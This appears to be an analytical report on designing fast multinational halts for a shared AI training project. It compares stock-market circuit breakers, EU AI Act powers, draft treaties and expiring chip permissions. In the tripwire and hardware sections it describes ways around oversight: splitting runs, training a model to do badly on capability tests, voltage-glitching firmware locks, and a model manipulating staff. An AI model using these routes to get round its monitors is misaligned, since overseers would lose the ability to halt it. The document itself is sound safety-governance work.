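The market first reached the new thresholds in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The exchanges later studied the halts with advisers from six trading and investment firms. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times of the halts to the second.

| Date (2020) | Halt began (New York time) | Lowest point of the day |
|---|---|---|
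| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% |

Each halt stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes after the halt ended.

The Chicago exchange that trades futures (contracts on the index's later value) was the slowest to halt. It did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff halted trading by hand when they heard of the breach on a conference call. This took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands during these delays over the four days. It would have taken longer if everyone had not seen the index falling and joined the call beforehand. In a project with split custody, a data centre that did not receive the automatic signal would similarly keep running after the others had stopped, and its staff might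 have no such warning.

The SEC concluded that the breaker stopped the market as designed without apparent harm, but that the evidence on whether it calmed prices was inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving little or no earlier trading for comparison. Prices also tend to settle during the morning with or without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, although buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen hardest. An AI halt has an easier task, because it only has to stop the chips, not calm a market.

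### 24 August 2015: too many halts and one too few

Separate rules halt single stocks. The first version, used in 2010 and 2011, stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), it halted large stocks too often, sometimes because of a mistaken trade. Its replacement, "limit up-limit down", responds to the prices traders quote instead of completed trades. According to *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), each stock at the time had a permitted band around its recent average price. For large stocks, the band was 5% either way for most of the day. If the best quote stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that stock stopped on every exchange for at least five minutes.

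On the morning of 24 August 2015, after share prices had fallen sharply in Asia, this rule triggered 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 1,058 of them were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. One fund paused 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Many of the shares inside the funds had not yet started trading, so it was hard to tell what the funds were worth.

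The halts also interrupted the recovery. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) notes that 60% of them came while prices were climbing back from their lows, because sharp rises trigger the rule just as sharp falls do. Similarly, an AI tripwire set off by large data transfers might trip again when staff moved a saved copy of the model between sites to restart the run.

The exchanges had agreed on how to halt trading but not on how to resume it. ICI, the trade body for investment funds, complained in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that some exchanges kept customers' orders during a halt while others sent them back, and that they set reopening prices by different methods. The funds had an interest in blaming the exchanges, but ThinkAdvisor's *Stock Exchanges Propose Fix to Prevent Another Wild Session* (2016) reported that the main exchange operators agreed a year later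 to change their procedures. Custodians would have a similar problem if their data centres restarted at different times or from different saved copies.

Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker failed to trip. The SEC's research note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that the official S&P 500 fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8% and the shares in that fund lost 8% of their value. The index used prices from each stock's home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange was slow to open many of its stocks that morning, and until it did, the index counted them at Friday's closing prices. With live prices, the index would probably have passed the 7% fall that triggers a halt. Its publisher has since changed its method.

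### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 p.m. the fall had reached 7%. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The market was open for about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breaker the same evening. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump, but its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

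Investors had other reasons to sell that week, since a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire and a business survey had been weak. But the thresholds were also badly chosen. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, calculates that the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone. By comparison, the S&P 500 fell 7% or more during the day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. China's two thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to fear being unable to sell for the rest of the day. US exchanges had dropped a similar design after October 1997, when their two thresholds were also low and close together and the second ended the day's trading.

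### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker can push prices towards the threshold that triggers it, because traders hurry to trade before the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory of this "magnet effect" in 1994, in a model with two trading periods. Traders who have to sell would normally spread their sales over both periods. If they think a halt may prevent them from selling in the second, they sell more in the first, which pushes the price down and makes the halt more likely.

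Suppose the index is down 6% and 20 traders each want to sell enough shares to lower it by another 0.08 percentage points. If each sells half now, the index will be down 6.8%, and buyers may return before the traders sell the rest. If they all sell everything now, the index will be down 7.6% and trading will halt.

The best evidence for the magnet effect comes from China. Jian, Zhu and colleagues studied second-by-second prices of index futures in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. Sudden price jumps became significantly more likely as the index neared a threshold, but not in a comparison period without the breaker. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the number of offers available to them didn't grow. The general downward trend and ordinary volatility showed no magnet effect, which may explain why some earlier studies that measured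 only those missed it. However, the breaker existed for only four days, and the market was already nervous.

The American evidence from 2020, however, suggests no magnet effect. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07% but recovered before reaching the 7% threshold. After each of the four halts it fell further but stopped short of the 13% threshold. The MWCB Working Group concluded that neither threshold had acted as a magnet. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. Exchanges have a stake in defending their own rules, but these findings rest on detailed trading data. Evidence on limits for single stocks is also mixed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite of a magnet effect.

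The two countries' experiences are compatible if the rush to sell as prices near a threshold depends on what happens when it trips. American traders in 2020 risked a 15-minute wait, with the next threshold six percentage points away, while Chinese traders risked being unable to trade for the rest of the day. The US threshold that ends trading for the day, at 20%, has never tripped, so nobody knows whether it would cause a rush. A breaker may also do harm without a visible rush. In a model by Hui Chen and co-authors, described by MIT Sloan, the mere presence of a breaker generally lowers share prices.

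### What a tripwire can measure

Circuit breakers work as well as they do largely because a share index is easy to measure. The table compares the index with two quantities that might trigger an AI halt.

| | Share index | Computing used in a training run | Test for a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New readings | Every second | Continuous, if every site has a working meter | Only when somebody runs the test |
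| Who can check it | Anyone who can see share prices | Custodians with access to the meters | People who have both the model and the test |
| Ways to stay below the threshold | Few, because many traders set the price | Split the run, or use unmetered chips | Delay the test, or train the model to do badly on it |
| Link to the danger | The fall is itself the emergency | Indirect | Closer, but the result depends on how testers question the model |

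Computing is the easier of the two to measure, and some draft treaties on AI use it for their thresholds. But a fixed limit on computing would become outdated, as the Dow thresholds did when rising share prices made them too strict. A computing limit would instead become too lax, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations.

A capability test is closer to what the custodians care about, but the developer being tested has more control over the result than any trader has over the S&P 500. If a test were due on Friday, engineers could add chips and finish the most valuable training by Thursday. They could also divide one long run into several that each stayed under the limit, or put off a test they expected the model to fail. Traders who rush towards a threshold make the market halt sooner, but a developer who rushed could cause a missed halt by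 taking the model past the danger point before anyone measured it. Custodians could make such evasion harder by running the tests themselves at unannounced times and treating a refused or overdue test as a breach.

The stale index of August 2015 also suggests that if a data centre stops reporting, the tripwire shouldn't treat its last reading as current. The S&P 500 had no fully independent backup calculation, which the SEC described as a single point of failure. An AI project would need a second, independent set of readings.

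Exchanges can also check a proposed threshold against decades of prices, as BOFIT did for China's. Custodians have no comparable record of AI emergencies, but they could replay the logs of past training runs to see how often a tripwire would have stopped a harmless one. This would expose a tripwire as oversensitive as China's threshold before anyone relied on it, but it would not show whether the tripwire would catch a real danger.

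### Restarting by rule

The rule that halts the US stock market also limits how long the halt lasts. After 15 minutes each exchange may reopen, with an auction to set a new price for each stock, and nobody has to prove that the panic is over. A false halt therefore does traders little harm, and no exchange or official can prolong it by withholding consent. In Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site training run, idle hardware would cost roughly $80 million a day, so a one-hour pause in training would waste about $3.3 million.

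A fifteen-minute halt gives traders enough time to read the news and change their orders. An automatic restart would also work after a lost connection to a data centre, but not after an alarming test result, which staff might need weeks to interpret. A halt triggered by such a result would need to last longer, which would make false halts more disruptive and give developers more reason to rush or avoid the test.

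## Multinational AI halts in EU law, draft treaties and chip licences

Unlike stock exchanges, which have all adopted the same rule for halting trading, governments have no shared rule for stopping an AI training run together. The European Union comes closest, because its AI Act lets the European Commission take a dangerous model off the market in all 27 member countries. The Act separately requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button for the people who oversee them.

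### From an expert alert to a withdrawn model

The Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

The process leading to an order can begin with an alert from a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support the alert, or 31 experts if every seat is filled. The panel's rules can let it vote by silence procedure, so the experts need not meet.

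The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, and it must first inform the AI Board, where every member country has a representative. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel replies.

The AI Office can then test the model, but *Article 92* requires it to consult the Board first. The article lets the Commission demand access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* extends that access to the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

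Finally, *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the company reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, but it doesn't have to. A company that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine takes longer than a request because the company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

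No member country can veto any of these steps. The Commission has to inform or consult the Board, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For models on the market before August 2025, those powers start a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

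The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, left Article 93 unchanged. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, its main relevant change was to give the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model. This should save time in an emergency, because the Office won't have to coordinate with national regulators over a company's chatbot and the model behind it. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the exceptions, which include systems used by courts, police and border authorities.

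### How fast the Commission could act

Article 5(3) of the 2026 regulation also provides a much faster route. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings and without an alert, evaluation or waiting period. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. This provision has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

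The table estimates how long each route would take with a well-prepared Commission and a cooperative company.

| Step | Limit in the rules | Ordinary route | Urgent route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel votes on an alert | None | 2 days | Not needed |
| AI Office assesses the alert and informs the Board | Two weeks from a complete alert | 3 days | Not needed |
| AI Office consults the Board, gets access and tests the model | Set case by case | 14 days | Not needed |
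| Commission prepares and adopts its decision | None | 3 days | 2 days |
| Company cuts off access | Set case by case | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | | 23 days | 3 days |

Two days for an urgent decision is optimistic. The Commission approved the sale of Banco Popular in 77 minutes, but another agency had prepared the file. To halt AI training, the Commission's own staff would have to show that the company had probably broken the law, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has followed every rule. A company might also argue that the Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures in a procedural regulation, since Article 93 doesn't mention them.

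The AI Office has so far acted more slowly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In late November, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

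The Act is also a poor tool for stopping a training run. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects who can use it, and Article 2 generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. The urgent power isn't limited to market bans, so the Commission might try to order a pause in training, but the company would have a good argument against the order in court. If the founders in Forethought's design built a dangerous model, the Commission could keep it out of Europe, but they could continue training it in their data centres.

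### The US-China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither government can use it to order the other to stop a training run.

Like the nuclear accident convention that followed Chernobyl, the channel could shorten the notification step. A warning would lead to a halt only if the government that received it believed its rival and found a legal power to act. The channel resembles an early stage of a longer plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In MIRI's *Summary* of its November 2025 draft treaty, the two countries set up secure contacts between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs before they negotiate binding limits.

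### Computing thresholds in the draft treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's full draft agreement, which would ban large training runs until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other plans and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow large runs until an evaluation found an unacceptable risk. No government has adopted either draft.

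Both use the amount of computation to decide which training runs the treaty covers, because authorities can measure computation before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 10²² | Developers need approval and accept monitoring |
| MIRI agreement | 10²³ | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement |
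| MIRI agreement | 10²⁴ | Ban on all training runs |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Left to AI safety institutes | Mandatory audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |

MIRI's ban would have covered leading models even in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the limit. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Forethought's project would need a special exemption from this treaty.

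A large data centre would pass these thresholds quickly. Scher and colleagues rate an H100, a common AI chip, at 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about four minutes and 10²⁴ in about seven hours. Sixteen chips running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors therefore have to be in place at a large data centre before training starts, because it could pass the thresholds overnight.

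The thresholds would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 10²³ to block models of the same ability.

### Who can pause a run under the MIRI agreement

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, would track chips and monitor training day to day.

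A training run above 10²² FLOP could start only after two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, had approved it in writing, so either country could stop a run from starting.

Under Article IV, paragraph 2(e), the Technical Body can order a pause to a run in progress if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the Technical Body considers the run safe. The clause suits an emergency because it requires neither a vote nor proof of a breach, but it sets no deadline for issuing or obeying the order. Under Article III, each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. If the dangerous run were American, the US could cancel the pause, and Article III doesn't specify whether the chips would stay off in the meantime.

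The Director-General can also change the computing thresholds immediately for 30 days when waiting would pose a security risk. The change then lapses unless the Council approves it. Paragraph 2(g) of Article IV requires a government that discovers a run above the thresholds to halt it. The Director-General could therefore make a dangerous run illegal within minutes by lowering the thresholds, but that paragraph doesn't set a deadline for the host government either.

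This is pre-delegated authority followed by a confirmation vote. The US or China could end the measure after 30 days by refusing to confirm it. It is unclear whether either could veto it sooner, because the emergency clause mentions vetoes only after the 30 days, while the general veto rule covers every decision of the Technical Body. Neither country could dismiss the Director-General on its own, since that takes consensus. At the pace of progress in Forethought's example, 30 days would be useful but short.

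Disputes would take longer, because a government would have five days to answer an inquiry under Article XI before the Council judged whether it had broken the agreement. Article XII allows sanctions and, in an emergency or as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyberattacks or military strikes. Checking that a site had stopped could also take most of a day, because the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to travel from an international airport to any large group of chips within 12 hours.

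The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a version of the same article, *Article IV*, with a different default. It lets a training run begin if the international agency hasn't responded within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a run can't begin without a response. That default is better for an emergency, because an agency in trouble may be unable to respond. Both versions include the power to order a pause, but neither sets a deadline for it.

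### Pauses under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would give the main judgement to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that already test advanced models in countries such as the UK and Japan. The institutes would set the computing threshold and approve how often evaluators examined a model during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, such as loss of control, governments would have to ensure that development paused. The recommendations include no deadline for the finding or the pause, and no rule on how many institutes must agree.

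They also leave a gap when the institutes are undecided. According to one sentence, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the next requires a pause only if they determine that it does. If an institute had seen alarming results but couldn't yet interpret them, the run might continue while it investigated. OpenAI's 30-minute rule avoids this gap by making a pause the default when staff are unsure.

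The country hosting the run would have the most influence over a pause. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, in which case other institutes would have to accept its results. The host government would also be responsible for enforcing the pause. If it wanted training to continue, it could therefore delay both the finding and the shutdown without a formal veto.

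Better tests would make it easier to establish that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that evaluators first decide what evidence would convince policymakers of the danger, then design tests to produce it. For example, a controlled trial of whether an AI model helps non-experts make a biological weapon would be more persuasive than a biology quiz, but evaluators would have to run it well before the emergency.

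The call for an emergency plan predates both drafts. It goes back to 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap on computing and asked governments to develop and test an emergency plan.

### Chips that need renewed permission

Every order described so far depends on someone at the data centre obeying it. Chips could instead be built to stop unless they keep receiving permission to run. In *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG), Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how several governments could share control of such chips.

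A small guarantee processor would check what each AI chip was doing, inside an enclosure that resists tampering. It would enforce a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The governments in charge, called approvers, would each hold a cryptographic key. In the basic design, permission would work like this:

1. All the approvers agree on a set of rules and sign it with their keys. The chip rejects rules that lack a signature.
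2. The rules carry an expiry date, for example three months away, and a clock in the device counts down to it.
3. Before that date, the approvers sign new rules. If they can't agree, a majority can extend the old ones.
4. If neither happens, the chip locks or falls back to a "baseline" that allows only limited use.

Aarne and Petrie intended the expiry date mainly to make users install the latest rules. Governments could also use it to stop the chips by letting the licences expire, even if a host refused to switch off its data centre.

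The majority extension is meant to stop one approver from threatening to lock everyone's chips unless the others make concessions, which it could do if renewal always required every signature. The threat would be worse if that approver had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips, because only it could then keep using them.

The number of governments needed to stop a run depends on how many signatures a renewal needs. If it needs *k* of *n* signatures, the permission lapses when *n* − *k* + 1 approvers refuse. With nine founders, any one of them can stop the run under a unanimity rule, but four must refuse under a six-of-nine rule and five under a simple majority. Aarne and Petrie also mention licences that would need a signature from only one of several major states. Any one of those states could then keep the run going, because a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

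If extensions are too easy to get, one approver could also secretly extend the old rules after the group had responded to a warning by agreeing on stricter ones, and use the old rules in some of its data centres. The chips there couldn't detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, having chips prove which rules they are running, or making it technically impossible to sign two conflicting versions.

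### Three months or one hour

Governments could not rely on the expiry of a three-month permission to stop a training run the same day. If they decided at a random moment to let the permission lapse, they would wait 45 days on average. With a one-hour permission, the chips would stop in half an hour on average, but any failed renewal would also stop them.

The table shows the trade-off for a 100-day run in which all nine founders must sign each renewal. It assumes, for illustration, that each signature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to arrive in time because of a technical fault.

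| Permission lasts | Renewals during the run | Average wait for a stop | Expected accidental halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 | 45 days | 0.0009 |
| 7 days | 14 | 3.5 days | 0.01 |
| 1 day | 99 | 12 hours | 0.09 |
| 1 hour | 2,399 | 30 minutes | 2.2 |

A six-of-nine rule would almost eliminate accidental halts, even with hourly renewals, if the faults were independent. But a damaged cable or an attack on a shared network could block several signatures at once, so an outsider might be able to stop the run without holding any key.

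Governments couldn't debate each hourly renewal, so computers would have to sign automatically until an official told them to stop. If a host government seized its data centres, the other founders could withhold their signatures, and the chips would stop within the hour unless the host had defeated the lock. With a three-month permission, the chips would keep running for weeks.

Chip licences could also expire at different times for different uses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips used for AI research could stop working when approvers disagreed, while those running finished products continued under the baseline rules. This would make a halt less disruptive, since customers could keep using existing models while training stopped.

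### How ready the hardware is

The complete system does not yet exist. In *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that building the system into new chips would take much longer. Adding it to the leading designs might take one to four years, and older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. If work had started in April 2025, when the report came out, the process would have finished between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

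Adapting existing chips would be faster. Engineers could attach a guarantee processor to them, for example by replacing the part that connects each chip to the network. New firmware, the basic code that controls a device, might also make them require periodic authorisation. But an attacker with physical access can sometimes get unauthorised firmware accepted by disturbing the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the firmware's signature. A government that hosts a data centre has that access, so a firmware lock would work better against a careless company than against a government that seizes the chips.

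In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected good on-chip controls to take another two to five years. They reported no significant progress since an earlier estimate in 2024. This is why MIRI's agreement starts with human inspectors and known data centres.

Some of the rules may be harder to build than the lock. A chip can count operations, but it often can't tell whether a computation is dangerous, because the danger may depend on what people do with the result. The fallback to limited use would also be very hard to build into early versions, so founders who wanted a lock soon would probably get one that turned chips off completely.

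### Abuse and sovereignty

Governments could use control over chips for purposes unrelated to safety, such as punishing a political opponent or a foreign company. Aarne and Petrie would therefore put the locks only in specialised AI chips, not in phones or personal computers. All the approvers would have to consent to new rules, and the baseline would always permit small computations. These limits would help against censorship, but less against an abuse that every approver supported. Licences for individual devices would be riskier still, because a government could refuse them to particular users.

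Under majority voting, a group of countries could pass rules that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or could demand that a leading country share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason. They also give an argument against a veto, which is that a large majority might need to restrain a single state that was gaining too much power. Countries could accept this if they didn't know which of them it would be used against, but the United States leads in AI and would probably expect to be the target.

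Countries would also worry about hidden weaknesses in a lock designed by a rival. The design could be open, so that experts from every country could examine it. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs didn't match. That would protect against secret access, but a bloc that could make its processor give a wrong answer on command would gain another way to stop everyone's chips.

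Some governments may reject any outside control over frontier research. Aarne and Petrie reply that if AI proves as dangerous as nuclear technology, governments will impose controls anyway, and the United States already restricts chip exports. Shared locks could give other countries more say and reveal less about what users were doing. This is a good argument for countries that depend on American chips, but a weaker one for the US, which would have to share its control.

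Aarne and Petrie themselves think that an agreement based on checking what chips do would probably be more stable than one based on locking them. If one country secretly broke the locks on its own chips, it could pull ahead while the other countries' chips stayed locked, whereas countries that had agreed only to checks could respond at once. Without a lock, though, a halt would again depend on the host switching off its own data centre.

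## Designing a fast halt for split custody without a standing veto

The founders of a shared project would have to build a halt procedure from arrangements that have worked elsewhere. The table counts time from the trigger in its third column, so a halt that looks quick may have followed weeks of missed warnings.

| Case | Who could act | Trigger | Time to first decision | Time to effect | Limit on one party's power |
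|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | The company | Security alert | Within 5½ hours | 5½ hours (first test); 6 days (training) | None |
| US order to Anthropic, 2026 | US government | Reported jailbreak | 4 hours after the first phone call | 9 hours after the call | None; no end date |
| UN Security Council, Kuwait, 1990 | Nine members, without a veto | Invasion | 11 hours | 4 days (embargo) | None; five members hold vetoes |
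| UN Security Council, Ukraine, 2022 | Same | Invasion | Vetoed within 2 days | None | Same |
| IAEA Board, Ukraine, 2022 | Majority of those voting | Seizure of a nuclear plant | 7 days | No visible effect | No vetoes |
| IAEA Board, Iran, 2019–26 | Same | Unexplained uranium traces | About a year | None; the finding took 6 years | No vetoes |
| CERN Council, Russia, 2022–24 | Majority of member states | Invasion | 12 days | 12 days to 33 months | One vote each; Russia had none |
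| CERN's beam dump | Any of 189 inputs | Stray particles | 80 microseconds | Under a millisecond | Staff can repair a faulty input |
| Banco Popular, 2017 | EU resolution board and Commission | Bank out of cash | 6 hours | 15 hours | Governments needed a majority to object |
| Sberbank's Croatian bank, 2022 | EU resolution board | Parent bank's warning | Same day | Overnight | Freeze ended after 2 days |
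| NATO jets over Lithuania, 2026 | Commanders on duty | Drone | Not public | 20–30 minutes | Members can veto the rules, not the shot |
| Iran sanctions snapback, 2025 | Any state in the nuclear deal | Iran's breaches | About 6 years | 30 days after notice | No veto over the sanctions' return |
| US stock market halts, 2020 | Nobody; automatic | 7% fall | About a second | Almost at once; a minute for futures | 15-minute limit |
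| EU AI Act, urgent route | European Commission | Urgent risk and apparent breach | 2 days (estimate) | 3 days (estimate) | No member country has a veto |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Technical body | Worrying capabilities | No deadline | No deadline | None; the US and China hold vetoes |
| Expiring chip permissions | Governments that sign renewals | Refusal to sign | Up to the governments | Half the permission's length, on average | Number of signatures required |

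Voting rules explain little of the difference in speed, as the IAEA's record showed. In the fast cases, somebody on duty (or a machine) already had the authority to act, and the warning sign, such as a bank having no cash or an index being down 7%, needed almost no interpretation. Most of the fast measures were also narrow or short, so a mistake would have done little harm. Decisions slowed down when the accused government controlled the evidence or had a vote, and when the others still hoped to negotiate.

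However, none of the fast cases involved a group stopping its own most powerful member. The drones came from outside NATO, and Sberbank's Russian owner had no vote on the EU's resolution board. The record is therefore good evidence that custodians could halt a run quickly after an accident, but much weaker evidence that they could do so while a member such as the US was taking over the data centres.

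### Four designs and three tempos

| Design | Agents out of control (minutes to hours) | Theft or seizure (days) | Runaway AI research (weeks to months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board vote | Too slow | In time only if the facts are plain and the host can't block it | Fast enough, unless members keep negotiating |
| Duty officer or small panel | In time if somebody is watching and willing to act | In time, unless the host controls the officer | Can start a halt but not sustain it |
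| Standing trigger | Too slow if it waits for objections | Too slow, unless the chips stop first | Good fit |
| Automatic tripwire | In time if it measures the right thing | Good for lost connections and large data transfers | Weak, because developers can train around a threshold |

Even the Security Council's resolution on Kuwait took 11 hours, so a board vote is better suited to the second stage of a halt, when the chips are already idle and the founders have to decide how long to keep them idle.

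A duty officer could halt training within minutes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes such a system for a project under the US government alone. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately with the help of only one designated senior colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the project's board.

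Forethought's kill switches couldn't be operated remotely under the same plan, because it assumes that the data centres have no connection to outside networks, for security. Even the US president would have to order a halt through the officer on site. The leaders of nine countries would have to do the same, so each data centre would need duty officers from several countries, including some who don't work for the host government. A separate line that carried only a stop signal might be a compromise, but attackers could also use it to stop the run.

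Warnings could reach the founders' capitals quickly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. In exercises, the State Department now aims to deliver them in under ten minutes.

Under a standing trigger, training would stop at a deadline unless enough founders objected. Any founder could block the halt alone if one objection were enough, but not if blocking it required a majority of the founders, with one vote each.

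A standing trigger suits slow emergencies best, because the founders could tie it to a trend. For example, if algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold in a month, training would stop a week later unless six of the nine founders voted to continue. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a trigger that also covers competitors. If a developer's model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause, and others would pause related work once notified. They would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. This would ease the fear that a halt merely helps rivals, but companies that agreed to pause together might violate antitrust law.

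Only an automatic tripwire could act before anyone had read the alert. The founders would have to decide whether to allow time for ruling out false alarms before the stop or after it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows that time before the stop. Stopping first is safer when a run can be restarted with little loss.

After a tripwire halts a training run, the run should stay stopped until somebody explains the alarm. Railways adopted a similar rule long ago. Perez quotes the 1898 rules of London's Metropolitan Railway, which covered small explosive charges that staff placed on the track as warnings. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

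The designs would work better in sequence than as alternatives. A tripwire would stop the chips, and duty officers would then have 30 minutes to clear the alarm or extend the halt to 72 hours. The founders would vote on any longer extension. Officers could also start the sequence themselves when they noticed something no instrument measured.

### How many custodians it should take

Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine custodians raises a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of the others. If any one custodian can stop the run, the chance of a false halt on a given day is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%. If two must agree, we subtract the chance that exactly one raises an alarm, 9 × 0.01 × 0.99⁸, which leaves 0.34%. A one-member trigger would cause false halts on about nine days of a 100-day run, while a two-member trigger would cause one about every 290 days.

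Suppose that each custodian recognises a real emergency with probability 0.6. At least one of the nine will do so 99.97% of the time, at least two 99.6% of the time, and at least five only 73% of the time. Requiring a second custodian therefore removes most false halts and misses very few emergencies, while requiring a majority misses more than a quarter of them.

Most halts would still be false, because emergencies are rare. If a real emergency occurred on one day in 1,000, about 1.1% of halts under a one-member trigger would be justified, compared with 22% under a two-member trigger. If a missed halt does 99 times as much harm as a false one, both triggers pass the test from the first section, though the one-member trigger barely passes.

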